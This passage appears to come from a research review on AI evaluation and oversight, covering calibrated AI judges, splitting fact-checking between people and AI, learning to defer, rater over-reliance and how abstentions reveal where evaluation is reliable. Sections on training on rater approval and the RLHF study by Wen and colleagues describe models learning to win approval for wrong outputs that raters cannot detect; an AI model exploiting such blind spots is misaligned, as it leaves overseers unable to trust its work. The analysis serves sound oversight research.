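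The guarantees have held under mild changes. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of language models and tested them on answers from another. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage was somewhat lower. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the top results were the same, but error rates stayed below the target. Even so, they advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model whose answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) supports this advice with its finding that reusing one calibration set across models can materially distort estimates of their accuracy.

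Larger changes, such as moving a judge to a new kind of task, are more dangerous. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarising. A formula that corrected a judge's confidence on one task made it less accurate on another 34% of the time. A simpler correction based on 16 labelled examples from the new task did so 9% of the time. Sixteen examples are enough to help adjust confidence figures, but far too few to certify an error rate below 5%.

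Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone without further assumptions. Two tasks could produce identical questions, answers and confidence figures, yet the confident verdicts could be mostly right on one and mostly wrong on the other. Only labels can distinguish them. Without such assumptions, calibration therefore can't be guaranteed on problems whose answers nobody can check, because there are no gold questions for them.

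The labels can also be wrong, and the method limits only disagreement with whoever or whatever supplied them. Badshah and colleagues got their labels from another small language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. At a 15% error target, their 14-billion-parameter judge covered 56% of NQ-Open cases with these labels. When they instead required an answer to match the reference word for word, coverage fell to zero, because many acceptable answers counted as wrong.

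### When a stronger judge makes the same mistake

Escalation helps only if the next judge is likely to be right where the first one isn't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including ones from different companies.

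Confident errors are even harder to catch, because a cascade never passes them on. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap judge, JEV, that settles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a stronger model. The judges in that study did little better than chance when comparing pieces of prose without a reference answer, but they remained confident, so a confidence threshold would catch few of their mistakes.

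Sending the confident verdicts to stronger judges might not have helped either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 83 of the cheap judge's confident errors with the verdicts of three stronger judges. In 82 cases, their median verdict was the same wrong answer. The label may be wrong in some of these cases, since four correct judges would also agree. A person would have to recheck the 82 cases to find out.

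### The cases left over

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends these guarantees to records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Its stated aim is to find out how much work a judge "can provably absorb", which leaves open what happens to the rest. Badshah and colleagues mark the remaining cases for human review, but nobody reviewed them, and the study excluded them from its results.

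The reported figures give a rough idea of how the judge would have done on the cases it passed on. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B settled 82% of cases and was wrong on about 18% of those. When it had to settle every case with search, it was wrong on 21% to 22%. It would therefore have been wrong on roughly 35% to 40% of the cases it passed on, about twice as often as on the others. The judge did abstain on harder cases, but most of the verdicts it withheld would have been right.

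A person given the same search results might settle nearly all of these cases, or might do no better than the judge. Only the second outcome would suggest that people are also unreliable on the cases where the judge abstains.

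## Splitting fact-checking between people and an AI by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had an AI system and crowd workers check the same sentences for factual errors. They used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and the crowd workers' verdict elsewhere. This combination was right more often than either alone, even though the crowd workers were less accurate than the AI overall.

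### The AI rater and the crowd

The study used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot wrote in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an answer about green lakes, is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs that agreed with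 it became its confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the AI's verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5.

The crowd workers did their own research online, and each sentence received about five or six ratings. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual workers on 75.1%. Majority voting raised the workers' accuracy to 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI's accuracy.

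### The split at 0.62

Jain and colleagues tried different confidence thresholds and got the best result by having people check every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The middle row of the table can be derived from the other two.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People's majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
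| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People got about 200 of the 280 low-confidence sentences right, compared with 169 for the AI. Adding the roughly 1,513 sentences that the AI got right at higher confidence gives about 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%. Splitting the work this way therefore corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced.

Of the roughly 236 sentences the AI got wrong, about 125 were above the confidence threshold, where nobody would check them. Even if people had made no mistakes on the 280 sentences below the threshold, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. Sending people more sentences wouldn't have solved this, because people were less accurate than the AI on the high-confidence sentences overall.

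The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so some of the 1.6-percentage-point gain may be luck. In a later round with new human ratings, the same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy. That is reassuring about the people's side of the split, but the round reused the same sentences and AI verdicts.

### Showing people the AI's work

An AI rater that has already searched the web can also show human raters what it found. Jain and colleagues divided a new set of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed nine of the groups different parts of the AI's output. They counted a form of help as causing over-reliance if it made raters less accurate on sentences the AI had misjudged.

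The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

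Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, even when they also saw the AI's confidence. Showing the verdict and confidence without the evidence also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. They can help even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, since a rater may still read the quotations correctly. Search results without the quotations made almost no difference. The same was true of a debate format, in which raters saw one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. The debate was about twice as long as any other form of help, and raters may have ignored it.

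Offering raters more money for accuracy didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI. Some groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters who had no AI help, those offered this bonus were 67% accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong, compared with 61% for those who weren't. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on these sentences than raters who had no help.

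The researchers repeated the version with search results and quotations and opened it to everyone who had taken part before, to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and the AI to 91.3%.

Part of that improvement probably came from practice. In the later round, people working without help were individually right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their majority vote with the AI gave the 90.3% above, and showing them the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. More skilled raters gained less from help and could lose more by following it.

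### How the study scored "Can't confidently assess"

Raters in all these experiments could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but were told to try to avoid both. Jain and colleagues marked "Can't confidently assess" as wrong and don't report how often raters chose it, so readers can't separate wrong verdicts from these abstentions in the accuracy figures for people.

The difference could be large. If raters never abstained, an accuracy of 75.1% would mean that 24.9% of their verdicts were wrong. If 10% of responses were abstentions counted as errors, only 14.9% of responses would be wrong verdicts, and the selective error rate would be 14.9/90, or 16.6%. The published figure is therefore consistent with both a crowd that is often mistaken and a more reliable one that abstains when unsure.

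This scoring can also hide over-reliance. Suppose raters judge 100 sentences on which the AI is wrong. Without help, they get 62 right and 23 wrong, and abstain on 15. With the AI's help, they again get 62 right, but they follow its output and give wrong verdicts on the 15 they would have skipped. Accuracy is 62% in both cases, so the study's measure would show no over-reliance, even though wrong verdicts rose from 23 to 38.

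A designer could still have good reasons for scoring abstentions this way. The people were the last step in the process, so a sentence they declined to judge would have had no verdict. The AI rater always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate". Leaving abstentions out would also have favoured any group that skipped the hardest sentences, making the ten groups hard to compare. Raters paid by the hour might also have skipped anything tedious if there was no penalty for doing so.

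These reasons justify counting abstentions as failures to produce a label, but not combining them with wrong verdicts. If a developer trains a model on the labels, a missing label usually does less damage than a wrong one. The researchers could have reported the shares of right verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions for each group without collecting new data. They also asked raters to state their confidence on a four-point scale but left those answers out of their analysis.

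### Learning to defer

The split at 0.62 depends only on the AI's confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) explains why this can go wrong. It describes a hypothetical system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The system is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes those on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the system's uncertain verdict.

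Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer". The system learns when to pass a case on by taking into account how accurate the next decision-maker is likely to be. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is. For a given case, let a be the probability that the AI's best answer is right and h the probability that the person's answer will be right. When all mistakes are equally bad and asking the person is free, the system should pass the case on if

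h ≥ a.

If asking the person carries a penalty of c and a mistake carries a penalty of 1, the condition becomes h − c ≥ a. For a person who is never wrong, h is 1, so the system should hand the person any case where a is at most 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, with c as the penalty for abstaining. A fixed threshold on the AI's confidence is therefore the best rule if people are equally accurate on every case, but it can fail when their accuracy varies.

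Suppose an organiser has two sentences to check and knows both probabilities for each.

| Sentence | AI's chance of being right | People's chance | Threshold of 0.62 chooses | Comparison chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about a rare enzyme | 60% | 50% | People | AI |
| A claim about bus fares in the raters' city | 85% | 95% | AI | People |

The threshold gives both sentences to the less accurate evaluator, for an average accuracy of 67.5%. Comparing the two evaluators and giving each sentence to the more accurate one raises the average to 77.5%. The AI's doubt about the enzyme isn't a reason to ask people, because they know even less about it. People are more accurate than the AI on the bus fares, even though the AI is 85% confident.

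In practice the system has to estimate h from past cases where it has both the person's answer and the right one. Mozannar and Sontag do this by giving the AI one extra output, "defer", next to the possible answers. The outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. On each training case, the loss is

−log q(right answer) − log q(defer)

if the person was right, and only the first term if the person was wrong. Training therefore raises "defer" on the kinds of case that people get right.

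With enough data and a flexible enough model, each output becomes proportional to the probability that choosing it leads to a correct answer. Suppose the AI gives "accurate" a probability of 60% and "inaccurate" 40%, and people are right on 90% of similar sentences. These numbers add up to 1.9, so the three outputs are 0.6/1.9, 0.4/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or 32%, 21% and 47%. "Defer" is the largest, so the sentence goes to a person. If people were right only half the time, the outputs would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the system would answer "accurate" itself.

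Joint training also lets a model with limited capacity concentrate on the cases that people find difficult. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later work that extends the method to several experts. An organiser could then decide whether to ask a person and, if so, whether to ask a crowd worker or a specialist.

Jain and colleagues point out that most of these methods treat the person's ability as fixed. Their raters improved by more than 7 percentage points between the first round and the last, so a system that had learned h from the first round would have passed too few sentences to them in the last.

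### When the AI's doubt is no guide to people's accuracy

Jain later led two broader studies. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-5-mini with people on questions about general knowledge, long documents, advanced science and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident relative to others of the same type, it was right 37.7% of the time. People's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time, so passing all of these questions to people would have made the results slightly worse.

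Accuracy varied by task more than the average shows. On low-confidence questions that required a web search, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. On those about long texts, people were right 37.5% of the time and the AI 62.5%. There were only 20 questions of the first type and 16 of the second, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern is the one Madras and colleagues warned about, since the AI was unsure on both types and asking people made sense only for the first.

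Xu and colleagues also tried rules that used both evaluators' confidence. The best rule was right on 69.3% of 952 test questions, compared with 69.2% for a threshold on the AI's confidence and 68.9% for the AI alone. The gain over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

The optimal rule depends on each evaluator's actual chance of being right, and stated confidence is a poor substitute for it. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People's confidence can mislead too. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

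### The limit of a combined system

Whether oversight is reliable on DeepMind's 280 low-confidence sentences depends on who checks them. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of them, the majority vote of people without help on 28.7%, and the majority vote of more practised people with the AI's evidence on 15.5%. If the organiser can tolerate an error rate of 20%, only the practised people with the AI's evidence are reliable enough. The AI's low confidence therefore showed where the AI was unreliable on its own, but people using its evidence could still check those sentences within that tolerance.

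A combined system fails on a case when every evaluator gets it wrong, or when one gets it right but the system uses another's wrong verdict. In the second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how common each situation is on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. The table compares the most common answer among three people with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model.

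| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

On its own, the AI was right on 65.3% of questions. Only the people were right on another 12.7%, so a system that always picked the right evaluator would reach 78.0%. Neither was right on the remaining 22.0%, so no system that has to choose between their two answers could get those questions right.

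Suppose a real system passes people a share s of the questions that only they get right, and a share t of those that only the AI gets right. Compared with using the AI for everything, accuracy changes by

12.7s − 15.5t percentage points.

Passing on half of each at random would lose 1.4 points. To gain anything, s must exceed 1.22 times t, so the system needs some ability to recognise the questions that people judge better.

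Few of the systems that Shi and colleagues tried managed this consistently. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human or AI evaluator. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, which overstates how well the rules work, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two evaluators. In practice, these systems fell well short of the 78% that was theoretically possible.

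Cases where the AI is unsure and the people also answer "can't judge" are much better signs of where a whole system stops being reliable than one evaluator's abstentions, which aren't enough on their own. In the DeepMind study, these cases can't be told apart from those where the AI was unsure and the people were mistaken.

Help from an AI can also make people more accurate while making the combined system less accurate. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving raters to edit them and answer the rest. People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers can't be sure the help caused this, because their records don't show whether raters ended up in the two conditions at random. Still, even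 if every question went to whichever of the two would answer it correctly, the system's accuracy would fall from 76.6% to about 71%, because people now made more of the same mistakes as Gemini.

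## Evaluators who become more confident in wrong AI answers

Raters who accept an AI system's mistakes can also become more confident in them, and a rater who feels confident has no reason to abstain. If this is common, abstentions will be rare on some of the tasks where verdicts are least reliable. In a study presented at AAAI 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested for this by asking people how confident they were before seeing an AI's answer, after reading it, and after researching it.

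### Twenty minutes of research

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For one question, freelancers had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The researchers reworded questions taken from textbooks so nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact text.

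Participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and its reasoning from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and set the slider again. They knew only that the AI was right most of the time. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and set the slider a third time. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

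The group with the list ended up right on 73% of the questions and the group without it on 74%. Someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75%. Experts who looked at the lists for the AI's twelve wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, which partly explains why the lists didn't help.

On average, confidence in the AI's answer increased during the research even when the answer was wrong. Participants' notes suggest why. One person had found nothing that contradicted the AI and wrote, "I really could have answered that the answer is 100% A." Another had researched a legal question without getting close to an answer and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." If the form had included a "can't judge" option, the second person might have abstained, but the first would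 probably still have chosen the wrong answer with confidence.

Finding nothing wrong is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and research exposes a wrong answer with probability q but never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing wrong, the probability that the answer is right is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − q)).

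This is 97% if q is 90%, but only 77% if q is 10%. Someone who knows no surgery should therefore barely move the slider after a search that finds no error. On average, they should lose confidence in the wrong answers. With q at 10%, they would expose one wrong answer in ten and be 77% sure of the other nine. Their average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 69%, and it would fall for any q above zero. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have overrated what their searches could find, unless the material online was misleading on those twelve questions.

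### What the remaining information is worth

Participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Without the list of research questions, the odds they gave the AI's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right (a difference of 0.72 in log-odds). At that ratio, if someone who starts with no idea ends up 67% sure of a wrong answer, they would end up about 80% sure of a right one. With the list, the difference in the published model is about 0.5, or a factor of 1.6.

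An organiser could use this difference by accepting only answers that raters are very sure of. The benefit depends on how widely confidence varies from case to case, which the study doesn't report. The table assumes that 75% of AI answers are right and that raters' confidence, in log-odds, follows a bell curve centred on 1.5 for right answers (82% confidence) and 0.78 for wrong ones (69%). Raters accept an answer if their confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

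| Threshold | Coverage, standard deviation 1 | Selective error rate | Coverage, standard deviation 2 | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 48% | 14% | 49% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| 95% | 6% | 6% | 21% | 17% |

With the smaller spread, abstentions are quite informative. At the 80% threshold, 35% of the answers that raters skip are wrong, compared with 14% of those they accept. But even then, an organiser who can tolerate only 5% errors would have to give up almost all coverage. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the odds that an accepted answer is right must rise from 3:1 to 19:1, so raters must be about 6.3 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues have released their data, so others could replace these assumed curves with the real ones.

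Participants in the study could not abstain, so it shows only that their confidence rose. Someone who went from 55% to 70% sure would still abstain under an 80% threshold. All the evidence about wrong answers comes from twelve questions and one 2023 version of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The participants were lay people working on specialised subjects, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker among experts or with better oversight methods. A surgeon would presumably have a much higher q on the surgery questions.

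### Deferring instead of abstaining

An earlier experiment seemed more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered four-option MMLU questions, first with help from an Anthropic chatbot and then, on different questions, without it. People scored 57.2% alone, the chatbot's best score alone was 65.6%, and people using the chatbot scored 75.4%. Participants credited strategies such as cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for specific facts.

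Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People working alone were 54% confident on average, slightly less than their accuracy justified. With the chatbot they were 80% confident, which was too high. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers into a weighted vote. On 84 of the 100 questions, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, so an organiser who accepted only these answers would have accepted about 16 wrong ones.

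Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess among the four options otherwise. Their solo accuracy then gives

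k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.572,

so k is about 43%. The chatbot was right on 57.2% of questions when asked directly, coincidentally the same figure. If people adopt its answer whenever they don't know their own, their accuracy will be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756,

almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, since the chatbot was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Longer conversations may also simply reflect harder questions, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people deferred. It found no such pattern in Bowman and colleagues' second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

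If people did defer to the chatbot on MMLU, they replaced their abstentions with answers they couldn't judge. Out of 100 questions, an honest person working alone would answer 43 and abstain on 57. With the chatbot, the same person would answer all 100 and get about 24 wrong. Accuracy would be higher than with guessing, but on 57 questions the person would add nothing to the chatbot's answer. A rater who defers in this way when grading an AI's answers approves every answer they can't assess.

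This strategy also stops helping as AI systems learn more. Once a system knows everything its raters know, the raters add nothing on the other 43 questions either, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

### Flaws that evaluators can't perceive

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) builds a general theory of evaluation on the principle that judgment can't go beyond perception. If a sound proof and a proof with a subtle gap look the same to a rater, the rater has to respond to both with the same verdict, the same confidence and the same chance of abstaining. Raters can't find such a blind spot by asking themselves what they have missed, because each proof looks sound. An organiser also can't tell from an approval alone whether the rater could have spotted the gap.

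Abstentions can still be useful when a rater can't distinguish the two proofs. The rater may know that the subject is beyond them, or that a quarter of similar proofs turned out to have gaps, and abstain on both, which at least marks the task as hard. Abstentions don't help when flawed work looks familiar and complete, because raters then have no reason to doubt that they can judge it.

### Training on what raters accept

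Training can make this worse by favouring whatever raters approve. Suppose raters judge 100 of a model's outputs on each of two tasks.

| Output and rater's response | Algebra | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong, rejected | 25 | 55 |
| Wrong, abstained | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong, accepted | 5 | 10 |

In an extreme case, training teaches the model to produce only the kinds of output that raters accepted, in the same proportions. The share of wrong outputs falls from 40% to 8% for algebra and from 95% to 67% for proofs. Before training, raters abstained on 10% of algebra outputs and 30% of proofs, which correctly suggested that the proofs were harder to judge. After training, they accept every output and never abstain, although two thirds of the proofs are wrong. This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, as long as raters can't tell some wrong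 outputs from right ones. Real training is less thorough, so raters would still abstain sometimes, but on a smaller share of the errors than before.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that raters working under time limits approved more of a model's wrong outputs after RLHF, sometimes with full confidence, although the model had barely improved at its tasks. Raters on the programming task had little reason to admit doubt, because a moderately confident answer never paid less than "unsure", even when it was wrong.

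Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in the reading task, the training code cut most of the stories too short for the model to answer the questions, and left the stories out of the reward model's input. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training made that model much more accurate. They did not repeat the tests with human raters, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It remains unclear how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

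### How well people know their own accuracy

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.75 for people without AI help and 0.70 for people with an AI assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages are similar to the scores of AI judges that report word probabilities. Individual scores varied widely, but each person answered only six test questions, so much of that variation may be noise.

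People's overall level of confidence is less dependable. Participants in that study underestimated their test scores, by about one question in six when they worked without AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiment, AI help raised scores on law school admission test questions by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4.

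Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy in the first of three experiments was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and confidence was 11.7% higher with the chatbot. Wharton Executive Education (2026) adds that confidence rose even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. At that rate, the net gain in accuracy would be only about 5 points.

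An organiser can correct for raters' general overconfidence by raising the confidence threshold, but that won't fix confidence that poorly separates right judgements from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests how much this separation matters, though it varied the AI's confidence rather than the rater's. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 66% of the time. Their accuracy after the advice was 67% when the AI's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, and 78% when its confidence separated right from wrong almost perfectly, because they could tell which advice to ignore. With near-perfect separation, participants also reached 78% when the AI was right only 55% of the time.

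### Better incentives

Lack of effort doesn't seem to fully explain these errors. Recchia and colleagues offered their last 39 participants $15 for each correct answer, on top of their ordinary pay. Confidence in wrong answers still rose, and accuracy was about the same as before. Shaw and Nave combined payments for accuracy with feedback after each question, which helped, but wrong chatbot answers still made people less accurate.

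None of these payments rewarded abstaining. A participant who couldn't judge an answer and copied the AI would earn an average of $11.25 from the $15 bonus, so copying was the sensible choice. Under Shah and Zhou's double-or-nothing rule with a threshold of 0.9, copying an AI that is right 75% of the time earns less on average than skipping. This should bring back abstentions from people who know they are deferring, like the participant who "had no choice". It would not affect people who feel certain, like the participant who was ready to answer "100% A".

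### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Bowman and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others which found that people and AI systems do worse together when the AI presents its answer before the person has tried the problem. An organiser could first ask for a blind judgment, with "can't judge" as an option, and record it. If a rater changes from "can't judge" to a confident approval after reading the AI's answer but can't point to new evidence, the organiser has good reason to check that case.

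Recchia and colleagues asked for a first judgment, but before any research, when most people knew very little. They also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers. This group averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but its scores varied far more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved almost everyone's accuracy towards the AI's own. That would make it hard for an organiser to tell which raters can judge the subject.

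Blind judgments are also more useful to combine with the AI's. If a person is right 73% of the time, the AI 75%, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 61.5% of two-choice questions:

0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.615.

When a person and the AI agree, their answer is right 89% of the time (0.5475/0.615), so the organiser can accept those answers and escalate the rest. The figure would be lower if people and the AI tended to miss the same questions. Agreement doesn't provide a check on the AI when the person has already adopted its answer.

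Blind judgment works only when raters can attempt the task themselves. A rater can decide which Lojban sentence is better before seeing the AI's choice, but can't judge a 50-page proof without reading it. Raters may also guess what the AI would say. Recchia and colleagues describe someone assessing whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. That person knows the claim in advance and may already be inclined to believe it.

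### Showing both sides

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for each of the two answers. These people moved less towards the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%.

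The arguments seem to have reduced confidence in right answers too, with no clear sign of a larger drop on wrong ones. The stated probabilities were also less accurate overall, with an average Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) of 0.376 compared with 0.329. When an AI is right three times out of four, a general increase in doubt mostly affects right answers. Under a threshold rule, the arguments would probably have produced more abstentions without targeting wrong answers much better. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, a similar debate format made almost no difference.

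Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people gave the right answer although GPT-3.5 had earlier given the wrong one. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. If a stronger model made consistent mistakes, raters would have fewer contradictions to notice, so an organiser would have to check some of the answers that raters confidently accepted.

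## Estimating where evaluation is reliable from abstentions and audits

An organiser can estimate how reliable raters are on each kind of task by checking a sample of their verdicts along with their abstentions. The procedure below combines steps from existing research and practice, but the full procedure still needs testing.

1. Record every abstention with the reason, the rater, the time spent and any aids.
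2. Model how the chance of abstaining depends on features of the task.
3. Audit a random sample of both verdicts and abstentions with a stronger check.
4. Estimate the error rate for each kind of task.
5. Repeat the audit when the AI model or the raters change.

### Recording and modelling abstentions

The form for recording abstentions should separate reasons that need different responses, such as missing expertise, missing information, lack of time and a faulty question. The record should also include any aids the raters used, because aids can change how often people abstain without changing how well they judge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy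 did not meaningfully improve. An organiser who introduced such an interface might see abstentions fall and wrongly conclude that the raters could now judge harder work.

Like Luby and Kadane's model of inconclusive findings, a simple model of abstention adds up several effects:

log-odds of abstaining = rater's caution + effect of subject + effect of length + effect of time limit.

The first term keeps differences between raters out of the other estimates. Suppose two raters review small bug fixes and changes to encryption code, all written by AI. The cautious rater abstains on 20% of everything, and the other abstains on 2%. If the cautious rater happens to get 80% of the encryption code and 20% of the bug fixes, the abstention rate is 16.4% for encryption code and 5.6% for bug fixes, although neither rater found encryption code harder.

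### Two kinds of task with the same abstention rate

Now suppose that raters share the work evenly and abstain on 100 of 1,000 bug fixes and 100 of 1,000 encryption changes. The two kinds of task look equally hard by abstention rate, but a random audit finds that 2% of the verdicts on bug fixes are wrong, compared with 30% of those on encryption code.

If raters give a verdict on a share c of cases, and a share e of those verdicts is wrong, then right verdicts make up c(1 − e) of all cases. Had the raters answered everything, their extra guesses might all have been wrong or all have been right. Their overall accuracy would therefore have been between

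c(1 − e) and c(1 − e) + (1 − c).

With c at 0.9, this gives 88.2% to 98.2% for bug fixes and 63% to 73% for encryption code. Both ranges are 10 points wide because the width equals the abstention rate. Where a range lies depends on e, which can't be estimated from abstentions. The worst case for bug fixes is 15.2 points better than the best case for encryption code.

The organiser can replace each range with an estimate by asking for a best guess after every abstention and auditing the guesses too. Suppose 45 of the 100 guesses are wrong for each kind of task.

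| | Bug fixes | Encryption code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 18 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Wrong guesses after abstaining | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Selective error rate | 2% | 30% |
| Error rate had raters answered everything | 6.3% | 31.5% |

With an error limit of 5%, the raters are reliable on bug fixes, but only because they abstain when they are unsure. Abstaining hardly helps on encryption code, because their verdicts are wrong nearly as often as their guesses.

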